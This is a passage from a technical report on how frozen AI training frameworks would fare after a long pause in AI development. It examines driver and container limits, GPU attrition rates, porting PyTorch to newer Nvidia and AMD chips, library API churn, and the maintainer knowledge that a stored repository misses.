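The last three rows matter more when the machine is frozen but the software is still changing. For instance, a supervised data centre might keep one approved driver for years while engineers in scenario C went on updating PyTorch. They could keep updating it only as long as Nvidia published compatibility packages for that driver.

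### What the container leaves out

Nvidia's backward-compatibility promise covers CUDA, but a training run also depends on other parts of the machine. A container shares the kernel of the computer it runs on, as Malka and colleagues explain. The driver, firmware and network equipment are also outside the container, and any of them can stop a run even when the program inside is fine.

Nvidia (2026) describes several such problems in the June release notes for driver 580.167.08:

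- The driver fails to start on some GPUs of the H100's generation if their firmware is older than a certain version.
- On one version of Red Hat's operating system, a kernel update left Nvidia's networking package without a file that Fabric Manager needed, so Fabric Manager failed at startup. The previous kernel didn't have the problem.
- Driver 595 didn't work properly with Amazon's network adapters on one type of server, and Nvidia had to add a fix.

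Maintainers regularly find and fix this kind of fault, usually within weeks. After a long pause, someone might have to diagnose several at once on machines that nobody had used for training in years.

The safest solution is to freeze the whole machine, with a kernel, driver and firmware that have already worked together. But a frozen operating system gets no security fixes, so few administrators would connect it to the internet. It also becomes difficult to install on replacement servers, whose newer parts may need a newer kernel. Newer kernels sometimes conflict with old drivers. Nvidia's developer forum has a thread, still active in June 2026, with a request to make the old 390 driver work with Linux kernels from 6.8 onwards.

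### The V100 after nine years

Version rules do not help once the vendor stops supporting the chip. Nvidia released the V100, part of its Volta family, in 2017, and for several years it was a standard chip for AI training. Nvidia and PyTorch are now withdrawing support for it in stages.

| Date or version | Change |
|---|---|
| Driver 580 | The last driver series to support Volta, along with the older Maxwell and Pascal families |
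| CUDA 13 | The toolkit no longer supports Volta |
| April 2026 | PyTorch drops its CUDA 12.8 builds and keeps CUDA 12.6 for the older chips |
| 15 June 2026 | Nvidia releases a new 580 driver, which still lists the V100 |
| 7 September 2026 | PyTorch stops making nightly CUDA 12.6 builds |
| PyTorch 2.14 | The last release with wheels that run on a V100 |

The table appears to contradict itself. Nvidia's notes for driver 580 list CUDA 13 as supported on Volta, while PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) says that CUDA 13 doesn't cover chips older than Turing, Volta's successor. The likely explanation is that the driver accepts CUDA 13 calls on a V100 machine, but the CUDA 13 toolkit no longer makes machine code for the chip. Owners of V100s therefore need CUDA 12 programs. Every NeMo release from 25.11 on contains CUDA 13, so 25.09 is the latest that might work for them.

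The loss of wheels does little harm to frozen code. A V100 cluster with a stored container and driver 580 can run the same software in 2030 as in 2026, provided its operating system stays compatible. But anyone who wants a newer framework on the old chips would have to compile PyTorch from source with a CUDA 12 toolkit, which PyTorch still supports. The project has kept one automated CUDA 12.6 build to catch changes that would prevent compiling, but that build wouldn't detect that a routine had become slow or inaccurate on a V100.

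The end of the driver series is more serious, because once Nvidia stops updating the 580 series, V100 owners will have to keep an operating system that works with its last version. The June release supports Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04, for example, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 to 10.

The same thing will presumably happen to newer chips. PyTorch's change affects Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, whose first chips came out in 2014, 2016 and 2017, so prebuilt support lasted about nine to twelve years. If the A100 (2020) and H100 (2022) had the same lifespan, wheels for the A100 would end between 2029 and 2032, and those for the H100 between 2031 and 2034. These dates are extrapolated from a single round of cuts, and neither Nvidia nor PyTorch has announced such dates. The chips in that round lost support together after a new major version of CUDA left them out, so the actual dates may depend on when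 Nvidia releases its next major versions.

A pause could lengthen or shorten Nvidia's support for old chips. If factories kept making existing chip designs, as MIRI's draft would allow, Nvidia would have a reason to support them for longer. If new designs continued and demand for training collapsed, old chips might lose support sooner. In either case, a framework frozen in 2026 for the H100 would probably have official drivers for the first five years. After ten years, its users might well depend on a stored driver.

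### How many chips would be left

Most good public data on GPU lifespans come from scientific supercomputers. The largest study covers Titan, which ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019 and had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs.

For about its first two years, Titan had GPU failures that interrupted work about once a week, against a forecast of once a day. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) describes how failures became more frequent from mid-2015. At the worst point, Titan was losing an average of 12 servers a day, each with one GPU. The cause was a manufacturing fault on the circuit board, not in the GPU chip, and heat made it worse. The laboratory wanted to replace the GPUs, but Nvidia had stopped making that model. By July 2017, the laboratory had found or commissioned about 9,500 replacements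 and kept the other 9,188 old GPUs running.

The old GPUs then failed about five times as often as the new ones. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job would run 57 hours between failures on 4,000 new GPUs and 11 hours on old ones. At those failure rates, a run on 16,000 chips, about the number Meta used for Llama 3.1, would stop every 14 hours on new GPUs and every three hours on old ones. Each stop loses the work done since the last checkpoint.

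The Titan records can be used to estimate a yearly failure rate, and so how many chips would survive a pause. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years. *SSH-Net* (2026), which uses a cleaned version of the same records, counts 19,319 GPUs. Of these, 3,093 failed first with a memory error too large to correct automatically, and 1,127 failed because the server lost contact with the GPU. Dividing the 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives about 4% a year. The true rate could be lower, since Titan had an unusual defect and some of these GPUs may have recovered, or higher, since the laboratory removed many GPUs before they could fail.

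*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same source to derive a much higher rate of 30% a year from an average of 2.8 years before failure. But most of the GPUs in the cleaned records never failed while under observation, and an average based only on failed units leaves them out, so the 30% rate is best treated as an upper limit.

Titan's cooler GPUs lasted much longer. Air entered the cabinets from the bottom, so the lowest GPUs were the coolest. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the survival charts for the bottom section of each cabinet as showing that more than 90% of the GPUs in the lowest positions were still working after six years, compared with just over 60% in the highest positions there.

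The table applies these rates to a fleet of 16,000 GPUs. It assumes that failures continue at a constant rate, that nobody can buy replacements, and that a run takes proportionally longer on fewer chips.

| Yearly failure rate | Basis | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years | Length of an 80-day run after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Titan's coolest positions | 14,700 (92%) | 13,400 (84%) | 87 days |
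| 4% | Titan overall, approximate | 13,100 (82%) | 10,700 (67%) | 98 days |
| 8.5% | Warmer positions in the same section | 10,500 (65%) | 6,800 (43%) | 122 days |
| 30% | *GATE* | 3,600 (22%) | 800 (5%) | 359 days |

In every row but the last, five years of attrition slows a large run but doesn't prevent it. The assumption of a constant rate is weak over ten years, because Titan's failures increased with age.

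There is less evidence about newer chips, but most of it is encouraging. Oak Ridge's next supercomputer, Summit, had 27,648 GPUs of the V100's generation. Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024* (2024) says that Summit was due to close after almost six years of service, and that the laboratory had already extended its life. Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had needed to replace Summit's GPUs in bulk. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, although Goedecke points out that it might have had unused spares. Goedecke also traces the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous interviewee quoted on social media. Still, recent chips use more power than Titan's, and continuous training may wear them out faster than scientific work did.

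Many owners replace chips long before they break, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. AFP (2025) reported that cloud companies had typically assumed chips would last about six years, and that critics now thought this too optimistic because chips become obsolete so quickly. A pause that restricted new designs would give owners less reason to replace old chips. If a pause let designs improve, owners might discard working H100s, and the frozen framework would lose the hardware it was written for.

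Surviving chips aren't always available, either. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs, including A100s and H100s. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, or down about seven minutes a day each. One error in a GPU's control processor took a server out of use for 23 hours. Cui and colleagues estimated that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover such interruptions. If the 13,100 surviving GPUs in the table's second row had to include those spares, a run could use between 10,900 and 12,500 of them. Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time and its H100s about a fifth, so a long training run might need more spares.

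The layout of modern servers creates another problem that Titan didn't have. An H100 server commonly holds eight GPUs, and tensor parallelism often uses all eight. If 18% of the GPUs had failed at random, only about one server in five would still have all eight working. To run the old recipe, technicians would have to move working GPUs between servers, or engineers would have to change the recipe's layout. The cluster would also need working switches, cables and power supplies, and these failure rates don't cover those parts.

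## Moving frozen code to newer chips

If the old chips wear out and nobody makes replacements, the owner of a frozen framework has to move it to newer chips. The stored container may not run on them, even with an up-to-date driver, because it includes code compiled for particular chips, and a new generation may be unable to execute that code.

### Machine code and PTX

Nvidia gives each GPU a version number called its compute capability. The V100 has 7.0, the A100 8.0 and the H100 9.0. In the next generation, Blackwell, data-centre chips such as the B200 have 10.0 and gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 have 12.0.

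Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that the compiler first turns a GPU routine into PTX, an instruction language for an imaginary chip. The compiler then turns the PTX into machine code for one compute capability, such as 8.0. Machine code runs only on chips with the same major number and an equal or higher minor number. Code for 8.0 therefore runs on an 8.6 chip, but code for 8.6 fails on an 8.0 chip, and neither runs on an H100, which is 9.0.

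PTX works across chip generations because the driver includes a compiler that can translate it for any chip with an equal or higher number, including chips that didn't exist when the programmer wrote the routine. Nvidia gives the example of a program compiled in 2018 for Turing, the V100's successor, that can run on a Blackwell GPU in 2025.

A single file, which Nvidia calls a fatbin, can hold both PTX and machine code for several chips. The driver picks the machine code that fits the chip and translates the PTX if none does. Without PTX, the file has nothing that a chip from a later generation can run. Nvidia demonstrated this with a small program that contained only machine code for compute capability 7.5, run on a card with compute capability 8.9. The program printed the card's name, skipped the GPU routine and ended without reporting an error, because it had no error checking. With checking,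 it would have reported "No kernel image is available for execution on the device," where "kernel" means a GPU routine, not the operating system's kernel.

PTX has become a weaker safeguard for the routines that matter most in training. Since the H100 generation, Nvidia has guaranteed some chip features on only one compute capability, and code that uses them runs on no other, even as PTX. Blackwell added a middle category of features that work across chips whose compute capability has the same major number. Most features in both categories concern Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. Nvidia recommends compiling CUTLASS, its open library of matrix routines, for a single compute capability on both the H100 and the B200. CUTLASS also contains slower alternatives for other chips, but a programmer has to compile those for the new chip too.

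### The Blackwell transition of 2025

In February 2025, a developer preparing PyTorch for the Linux distribution Debian found that the standard download had machine code for chips with compute capability 5.0 to 9.0 but no PTX (Debian, 2025). The developer planned to add PTX to Debian's version, but worried that the file might become too big to link. PyTorch's *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update* also gives file size as one reason for removing support for old chips from some builds.

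The standard download could not run on Blackwell. In *Is there a PyTorch build that supports NVIDIA RTX 5090*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, the owner of a new card reported that a CUDA 12.6 build stopped with the "no kernel image" error. The accompanying warning listed supported chips only up to 9.0. PyTorch can detect a chip that it has no code for. In another thread, *PyTorch support for sm_120*, PyTorch 2.5.1 reported that an RTX 5060 was available and then failed on the next command, which moved a single random number to the card.

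Nvidia told developers that its Blackwell GPUs needed driver 570 or later, and that CUDA 12.8 was the first toolkit to support them directly. On 23 April 2025, PyTorch (2025) released version 2.7 with Blackwell support and builds for CUDA 12.8. The first RTX 50 cards had gone on sale at the end of January, so owners waited almost three months for a stable release, although test builds and an Nvidia container came sooner. Nous Research, an AI company that trains models on its own modified torchtitan, received B200 data-centre GPUs before they were fully supported by PyTorch and Triton, the compiler that torch.compile uses to generate GPU code. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* mentions "many early frustrations" as a result. Active maintainers added the missing support within months, but frozen code would lack it until someone rebuilt the code.

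The next transition should be easier for code frozen in 2026. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* gives the compute capability of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, as 10.7, so Rubin should accept machine code compiled for the B200. On 4 November 2026, Nvidia announced full support for Rubin in CUDA 13.5. Whether frozen code runs on chips after Rubin depends on whether the build contains PTX, which PyTorch has included in only some builds. The CUDA 12.8 build of version 2.7.1 included it, according to Red Hat's *Reduce TORCH_CUDA_ARCH_LIST?*, but in version 2.11 only the CUDA 13.0 builds for Linux did, according to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*.

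The table applies Nvidia's rules to three builds. The last column is a hypothetical later chip.

| Frozen build | Contents | B200 (10.0) | Rubin (10.7) | Later chip (13.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch download, February 2025 | Machine code for 5.0 to 9.0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| PyTorch 2.11, CUDA 12.8 | Machine code for 7.5 to 12.0 | Runs | Should run | Fails |
| PyTorch 2.11, CUDA 13.0, Linux | Machine code for 7.5 to 12.0, PTX for 12.0 | Runs | Should run | Should run through PTX |

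Nvidia's numbers don't follow release dates, which limits the usefulness of the PTX in the last row. PTX for 12.0 won't work on Rubin, which is the newer design but has a lower number, 10.7. The table also covers only PyTorch's ordinary routines. Routines compiled with the one-chip setting for the B200 would not load on Rubin. torch.compile, which generates its own GPU code, couldn't target Rubin until PyTorch (2026) released version 2.14 on 2 September. Anyone with an older version might have to turn torch.compile off and accept a slower run.

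### A rebuilt PyTorch 2.5

Someone with the source code can recompile the old PyTorch with a new toolkit instead of relying on PTX. This creates machine code for the new chip and leaves PyTorch's functions as the frozen framework expects them.

In *Request for Official CUDA and PyTorch Support for RTX 5080/5090 (sm_120)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user called The Architect described trying to run PyTorch 2.5.0 on an RTX 5080, a Blackwell chip. PyTorch's build files rejected the chip's number, so the user edited the file that lists permitted chips, set the build to produce PTX and machine code for compute capability 12.0, and compiled PyTorch with CUDA 12.8. After some failed attempts, the user reported that the result was "stable and fully functional."

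The evidence for this was one command that printed the card's name, compute capability, memory and number of processors. PyTorch gets that information from the driver without running any GPU routine, and the RTX 5060 owner's unmodified build had also detected the card before failing. So the report shows that PyTorch 2.5.0 compiled with the new toolkit and loaded on a machine with the new card, but not that it could run a multiplication, a training step or communication between several GPUs. Another user asked for the build script to fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning would have been a better test, but the thread ends there.

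Even a successful training run on one card would have been weak evidence that frozen code can be moved to newer chips after a long pause. PyTorch 2.5 was only a few months old, and the move was from one CUDA 12 toolkit to another. After five years, the old source code might need a compiler several major versions newer, which might reject code that older versions accepted. One skilled user's success also wouldn't show how many others tried and gave up.

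The method is also limited because Nvidia doesn't publish the source code of cuBLAS or cuDNN, so the owner of a frozen stack can't recompile them for a new chip. Nvidia's Blackwell guide says cuBLAS and recent versions of cuDNN should still run because they include PTX. But it recommends upgrading both, since translating cuDNN's routines takes time and may not give full speed. It also says routines highly specialised for one chip's Tensor Cores should "ideally never" run through PTX.

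### From a new chip to an edited framework

Most people would upgrade PyTorch instead of patching an old version, but each upgrade tends to require another. Blackwell chips, for example, needed driver 570 and code from CUDA 12.8, and the first stable PyTorch release with that code was 2.7. A framework written for PyTorch 2.5 then had to work with any functions that had changed in between, and every other package in the container had to support the new versions.

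Red Hat, which sells Linux and AI software to companies, planned to support Blackwell in release 1.5 of its AI software and tried to move to CUDA 12.8, according to one of its tickets. Several other packages didn't support that toolkit, so its engineers went back to CUDA 12.6 and eventually to 12.4, and Blackwell support had to wait for a later release with a newer PyTorch. The ticket is now closed. Red Hat succeeded because the publishers of the other packages were updating them too. In scenario B, where work on training software stops, the publishers of training packages wouldn't be making those updates.

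A user with an RTX 5050 describes a different obstacle in *RTX 5050 (sm_120) Support Timeline*. PyTorch 2.5.1 had no code for the card, and version 2.9.1 gave security errors when the user tried to load existing speech models. The likely cause is that PyTorch 2.6 began refusing, by default, to load files that contain arbitrary Python objects, because such files can run malicious code. The same change could also stop a frozen framework's checkpoints from loading. The fix may be a single argument in the code, but whoever makes it needs to understand the error.

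Old and new chips can also need different versions of the stack. From PyTorch 2.11 onwards, no single prebuilt version supports both the V100 and the B200, because the CUDA 12.6 build supports chips only up to the H100 and builds for later toolkits support only Turing and newer chips. According to PyTorch, keeping V100 support in the newer build would have prevented an update to cuDNN, whose newer versions had dropped support for that chip. After a pause, someone assembling a cluster from surviving chips of both kinds would have to run separate jobs on each kind or compile a version of PyTorch that supports both.

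The intermediate versions disappear as well. PyTorch stopped making prebuilt versions with CUDA 12.8, the first toolkit to support Blackwell, in April 2026, after only about a year. Those versions were the closest to a framework frozen in early 2025. They are still online, but nobody could have stored them at the start of a pause that began before they existed. After a long pause, an engineer might have to choose between the frozen PyTorch and one many versions later.

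### How often library interfaces change

The amount of editing depends largely on how many of the functions a framework calls have changed since its last update. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) covers 830 functions, classes and methods that developers had deprecated, or told users to stop using. These came from 33 Python libraries, with 52 from PyTorch. He and Xiao wrote a working call for each one and reran it on every later release until it failed.

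Of the 830 deprecated calls, 569 (68.6%) still worked in the release that announced their deprecation. The other 31.4% had already stopped working, so users who followed the release notes got no advance warning. The timing figures imply that at least 606 calls (73%) had failed by August 2025. Calls that still worked after developers removed the original code usually did so because the old name had been kept as an alias for the new function.

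Most repairs would be small. Among functions, 59% of the replacements took the same parameters as the original, so an engineer would only have to change a name or an import. The other 41% differed, most often by adding a parameter. The share that differed was 32% for classes and 29% for methods. Not every difference breaks an existing call, because a new parameter may have a default value.

These rates apply only to interfaces that developers had already marked for replacement, so they aren't the share of all PyTorch functions that change in a year. The study doesn't report PyTorch's survival rate separately. It also leaves out functions that disappeared without a named replacement and functions that kept their names but changed behavior.

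*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of updates that break other people's programs. Existing tools were good at detecting removed or renamed functions, but much worse at detecting changed behaviour. Minor releases regularly broke programs, although by convention they shouldn't. The largest source of breaks was indirect dependencies, the packages that a program's own packages need. A list of the functions a framework calls would therefore miss much of the risk.

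Recent changes to PyTorch's distributed code illustrate the problem. torchtitan relies on DTensor, PyTorch's format for a block of numbers split across GPUs. Each DTensor operation needs a rule for splitting its inputs and outputs. Between January and September 2026, PyTorch's developers increased the number of operations with rules from 585 to 1,239. They also made some rules stricter. According to PyTorch, code that used to match a rule by accident may now be reported as needing to move data between GPUs first. Someone running an old torchtitan on PyTorch 2.14 might therefore see a new error or extra communication, even though torchtitan's code had not changed. The same release renamed some communication functions and changed a default so that the compiler overlaps communication with computation.

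PyTorch's developers also introduced a limited set of fixed interfaces for compiled add-ons in version 2.8, and from version 2.14 PyTorch's image library, TorchVision, no longer needs a new release for each new PyTorch version. Frozen frameworks would last longer if the distributed-training code became similarly stable, but PyTorch still labels almost every new feature in its September release notes as unstable, including the distributed ones.

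### Running fast on the new chip

Even if the repairs succeed and the frozen framework trains on new chips, it would lack the speed improvements that engineers make for each generation. A March 2026 test of torchtitan gives an idea of how much slower training can be without them.

PyTorch's developers and the cloud company Nebius used 256 B200 GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Each token uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different GPUs, so every layer has to send tokens to the right GPUs and bring the results back. General-purpose communication routines are slow at this because the amount of data changes at every step.

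According to PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training*, torchtitan processed 651 tokens per second with a 16-bit number format and its standard communication code. Switching to DeepEP, the Chinese company DeepSeek's communication library for this kind of model, raised that to 859, a gain of 32%. Adding MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which every 32 numbers share a scaling factor, raised it to 918, for a total gain of 41%. At these speeds, a run that takes 80 days with both changes would take about 113 days without them.

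DeepEP, the communication code, provided 208 of the 267 extra tokens per second, and the MXFP8 format provided only 59. The test may understate the value of MXFP8, because torch.compile couldn't yet use it in the model's ordinary layers while tensor parallelism was on, so only the experts benefited. Other PyTorch tests in the table found larger gains from MXFP8 alone. The developers checked the format's effect on learning only with a 16-billion-parameter model, for 1,500 steps. The loss curves matched, but that test didn't include DeepEP, so it didn't cover the combination that produced the 41% gain.

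DeepSeek developed DeepEP on the older H800 chip, so a frozen framework without it is slower than it could be on both old and new hardware. MXFP8 needs Blackwell's circuits to run at full speed. Code written before Blackwell can't use MXFP8 at all, so its owner pays for circuits that go unused.

The 651 tokens per second also came from an up-to-date torchtitan with two options switched off. Code frozen before the B200 existed would probably do worse. Nvidia has published much bigger gains from software alone on its GB300, an improved Blackwell system, but Nvidia sells the chips and chose the starting points.

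| Software change | Model | Chips | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEP in torchtitan | DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 256 B200s | 1.32× |
| DeepEP and MXFP8 in torchtitan | DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 256 B200s | 1.41× |
| MXFP8 alone (PyTorch's *MXFP8 Training for MoEs*) | Llama 4 Scout | 256 GPUs, GB200 | 1.30× |
| MXFP8 alone (PyTorch's *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan*) | Llama 3, 70B | Up to 1,856 B200s | 1.22–1.28× |
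| Six months of updates to Megatron Core | DeepSeek-V3, 671B | GB300 | 1.5× |
| Nvidia's contributions to torchtitan | DeepSeek-V3, 671B | GB300 | About 6× |

A sixfold gain probably means that the first version was barely tuned for this kind of model on this system. A frozen framework would be just as untuned on a new chip. At one-sixth the speed, an 80-day run would take 16 months. Megatron Core's smaller gain suggests that code its vendor had already tuned loses less speed.

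Some of the tuning is finding better settings. Nous Research found that DeepEP's defaults didn't suit the B200. The library used 24 of the chip's processor blocks for communication. Raising that to 128 cut the time to send tokens out within a server from 280 to 122 microseconds, and the time to collect the results from 334 to 127. The benchmarking tool crashed whenever the engineers tried to change this setting, so they had to fix it first. They already knew torchtitan well, and their diary of work on DeepEP runs from 14 November to 9 December.

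Moving to newer chips could be worthwhile even with a badly tuned framework. Megatron Core reaches 857 trillion operations per second on a GB200 GPU in a 16-bit format, compared with about 465 trillion for Megatron-LM at its best reported H100 utilisation. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a GB200 GPU running 40% below its reported speed would still be slightly faster than an H100. If it lost five-sixths of that speed, the owner would do better to keep the H100s.

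### AMD's Megatron-LM images

A pause might leave someone with chips from another vendor. AMD's GPUs can't execute Nvidia's machine code, and AMD's drivers don't translate PTX, so a frozen Nvidia container can't use them. PyTorch has builds for ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, so much of a framework's Python code can stay the same. Routines written directly in CUDA have to be ported, which coding agents have begun to do.

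AMD has done this work for Megatron-LM and publishes the results as container images. Its *Megatron-LM training performance testing version history* (2026) lists 14 images up to June 2026. The table shows a selection.

| Image | ROCm | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| v24.12 | 6.1.0 | 2.4 |
| v25.4 | 6.3.0 | 2.7 |
| v25.8 | 6.4.3 | 2.8 |
| v25.9 | 7.0.0 | 2.9 |
| v26.1 | 7.1.0 | 2.10 |
| v26.3 | 7.2.0 | 2.10 |

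AMD's containers change at a similar pace to Nvidia's, and new AMD chips also push users towards new software. PyTorch 2.8 added support for AMD's gfx950 architecture on ROCm 7, and AMD's images moved to ROCm 7 with v25.9. That image was also the first to list Primus, AMD's own training framework, among its components, and AMD now publishes the images under the Primus name. Anyone who archived only the Megatron-LM repository, or only the images under the old name, would miss AMD's later work.

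Until PyTorch 2.14, torch.compile had no fast routine on AMD chips for the grouped matrix multiplications in mixture-of-experts models, so it ran them one at a time in a slower loop. It already had one for Nvidia chips from the H100 onward. Code frozen before September 2026 would still use the slow loop on AMD hardware unless its owner upgraded PyTorch and made any edits the new version required.

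## What is lost when the maintainers leave

Porting a framework takes people who understand it, and many of them would move to other work during a pause. Part of what they know is in the repository, which holds the project's code and edit history. The rest is in discussion threads, on company systems or in their heads, and an engineer who starts from a stored copy of the repository won't have it.

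### What a copy of the repository leaves out

Many design choices look arbitrary to anyone who wasn't there when the maintainers made them. One torchtitan routine for mixture-of-experts models runs a forward pass and a backward pass at the same time, with the backward pass in its own thread. *Enable PP and EP overlap for MoE* (H-Huang, 2025) introduced this design as "Option 2" from an earlier GitHub issue (a discussion of a bug or proposal). The comparison with the other option is in that issue, and downloading a repository doesn't download its issues. If the two passes ever block each other on a newer PyTorch, an engineer might switch to the other option without knowing why the developers didn't choose it.

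A larger change to torchtitan's defaults is better documented. On 26 August 2026, nine days after announcing the redesign that stopped torchtitan from confusing slices with whole tensors, PyTorch's developers made a different method, spmd_types, the default. They explained in their log that programmers using spmd_types state how each tensor is split, and that an optional checker catches mistakes during development without adding overhead in a real run. They also reported that, on a small test model, spmd_types was up to 46% faster than the older method without compilation and 5–9% faster with it. A copy of torchtitan from that month probably contains all three methods, but the explanation for the change is on PyTorch's website.

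The log is new. Backlist's *PyTorch now has public developer logs* describes it as part of a move by Meta to publish notes it used to keep internal. Meta still keeps some details private. When it published its PyTorch plans for the first half of 2026, it removed "a few references to internal systems and teams."

Maintainers also know which combinations of options nobody has tried. In October 2026, Olatunji Ruwase, whom the PyTorch Foundation names as DeepSpeed's project lead, changed how DeepSpeed restores the high-precision copy of a model's parameters from a checkpoint. According to the note attached to the change in DeepSpeed's commit log, Ruwase had tested three ZeRO stages and three checkpoint formats in one 16-bit number format. The other 16-bit format, mixture-of-experts models and offloading to disk, which frees GPU memory, were still untested. These options allow 72 combinations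 in principle, and Ruwase's tests covered at most nine.

An untested combination of features can fail without raising an error. Until August 2026, DeepSpeed saved incomplete checkpoints from runs that used both ZeRO's third stage and AutoTP, DeepSpeed's own tensor parallelism. Both ways of exporting the model left out the tensor-parallel slices. Someone could have trained for weeks and then found part of the model missing from the file.

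Documentation covers such gaps only roughly. According to DeepSpeed's package page, Huawei has validated the framework on its Ascend chips but DeepSpeed's own developers have not. The page lists Nvidia chips only up to the H100's generation, although the developers ran their full test suite on B200s in November 2026. *3outeille/transformers backend (Dense model only)* (3outeille, 2025) added support in torchtitan for models from Hugging Face's Transformers library, with four kinds of parallelism in any combination. Five of the tested models have roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their results are little evidence about a model fifty times larger.

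Experienced developers know where the usual tests are blind, too. In July 2026, Masahiro Tanaka combined DeepSpeed's tensor parallelism with expert parallelism, which puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Without a correction, the experts' gradients come out too large by a factor $c$, the number of tensor-parallel GPUs. Training with Adam hides the mistake. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $m$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $v$, so multiplying every gradient by $c$ barely changes the update:

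$$\frac{c\,m}{\sqrt{c^2 v}+\epsilon} \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mistake still affects gradient clipping, which shrinks all the gradients when their combined size exceeds a limit. The inflated expert gradients push the total over that limit too often. Tanaka tested with SGD, a simpler optimiser, because its updates grow in proportion to the gradient and so reveal the bug. If a later engineer replaced SGD with Adam because Adam is the usual choice, the test would pass even with the bug.

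Ruwase fixed another silent fault in October. When a group of gradients contains an infinite or undefined value, DeepSpeed records the group's size as −1, its internal marker for failure. Another routine squared the group sizes, added them and took the root to get the overall size, which turned the −1 into an ordinary-looking 1. DeepSpeed then updated the model with the bad gradients instead of skipping the step. Apparently whoever connected the two routines had forgotten what −1 meant or never knew, and the project still had active maintainers at the time.

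### Hangs and release tests

Hangs probably take the most experience to diagnose. When GPUs add up their gradients, each one waits for all the others, so a single missing GPU can stop thousands. A timer eventually ends the wait, but the errors come from the GPUs that were waiting, and the one at fault may have logged nothing. An engineer has to work out which operation each GPU had reached and find any that never joined the others or started a different operation. The cause could be a crashed process, a bad cable or a line of code that only some GPUs ran. In March 2026, PyTorch published a guide to Flight Recorder, its tool for diagnosing these timeouts.

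Sometimes the fault is several layers below the framework. After PyTorch's developers moved to version 3.6 of the Triton compiler, some of their GPU tests hung. According to Weekly Project News, a newsletter that summarises activity on software projects, the developers suspected that GPU threads were stuck waiting for each other in code that Triton had generated. They compared the PTX code generated by versions 3.5 and 3.6, tested the changes between the two versions to find the cause, and planned to reverse the update. An engineer reviving a framework alone could follow the same steps, but would first have to suspect a compiler that may not appear in the framework's code or the recipe.

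Release testing also relies on arrangements outside the repository. DeepSpeed's code includes instructions for automatic tests, but Ruwase's message of 4 November 2026 shows that they were a poor guide to how the developers were testing. Three of the GPU test jobs were switched off. The job for the full suite had a limit of 180 minutes, but the suite had taken almost four hours on a machine with four H200s. Ruwase reported full runs on that machine and on one with four B200s, with more than 5,000 tests passing on each. Eight days later, DeepSpeed released version 0.20.0. A copy frozen that week would contain the disabled jobs and the time limit, but its owner would have to find machines to run the full suite.

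Much of Megatron-LM's review process happens between colleagues at Nvidia. Nvidia's *How to Submit a PR* explains that a file in the repository assigns each part of the code to a group of expert reviewers. The file names the groups but not their members. Changes to Megatron Core also need approval from a final reviewer. If nobody reviews a change, an Nvidia employee can ask in a Slack channel, arrange a meeting with a maintainer or message the engineer on call, while an outside contributor can tag the engineer on call.

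Most of the reasoning behind Megatron-LM was probably never public. RepositoryStats' *NVIDIA / Megatron-LM*, a page from late 2024, lists 5,319 commits but only 52 merged pull requests, the changes that developers propose and discuss on GitHub. Nvidia moved development to GitHub a year later, and the repository now has 8,603 commits. At least 61% of them predate the move, and any review comments on nearly all of those are presumably on Nvidia's own systems.

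Developers can choose to write more down. When Guokai Ma added fast GPU routines to DeepSpeed in November 2026, each came with a plain PyTorch version of the same calculation. The plain version is the reference for tests, runs when the fast one can't, and shows anyone porting the routine to another chip exactly what it must compute.

### How many people hold the knowledge

Programmers describe this risk with the truck factor, the number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before a project stalls. Measuring it directly would require losing those people, so estimates rely on records of who made which edits. The Linux Foundation's dashboard identifies the people who make at least 51% of a project's contributions. The table similarly gives the fewest people who account for half of all commits, using counts from Ecosyste.ms, a public database of software projects. Where the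 database gives only the top committer's share, $s$, the table shows the minimum possible number, which is $0.5/s$ rounded up. The last three rows are older projects whose main work has since stopped or moved elsewhere.

| Project | Commits | Committers | Top committer's share | People behind half the commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed, to May 2026 | 3,142 | 457 | 14% | 9 |
| DeepSpeed, latest year of that record | 375 | 97 | 20% | At least 3 |
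| Megatron-LM, 2024 record | 1,948 | 100 | 13% | At least 4 |
| torchtune | 759 | 81 | 16% | At least 4 |
| FairScale | 704 | 77 | 24% | At least 3 |
| Alpa | 666 | 52 | 45% | 2 |

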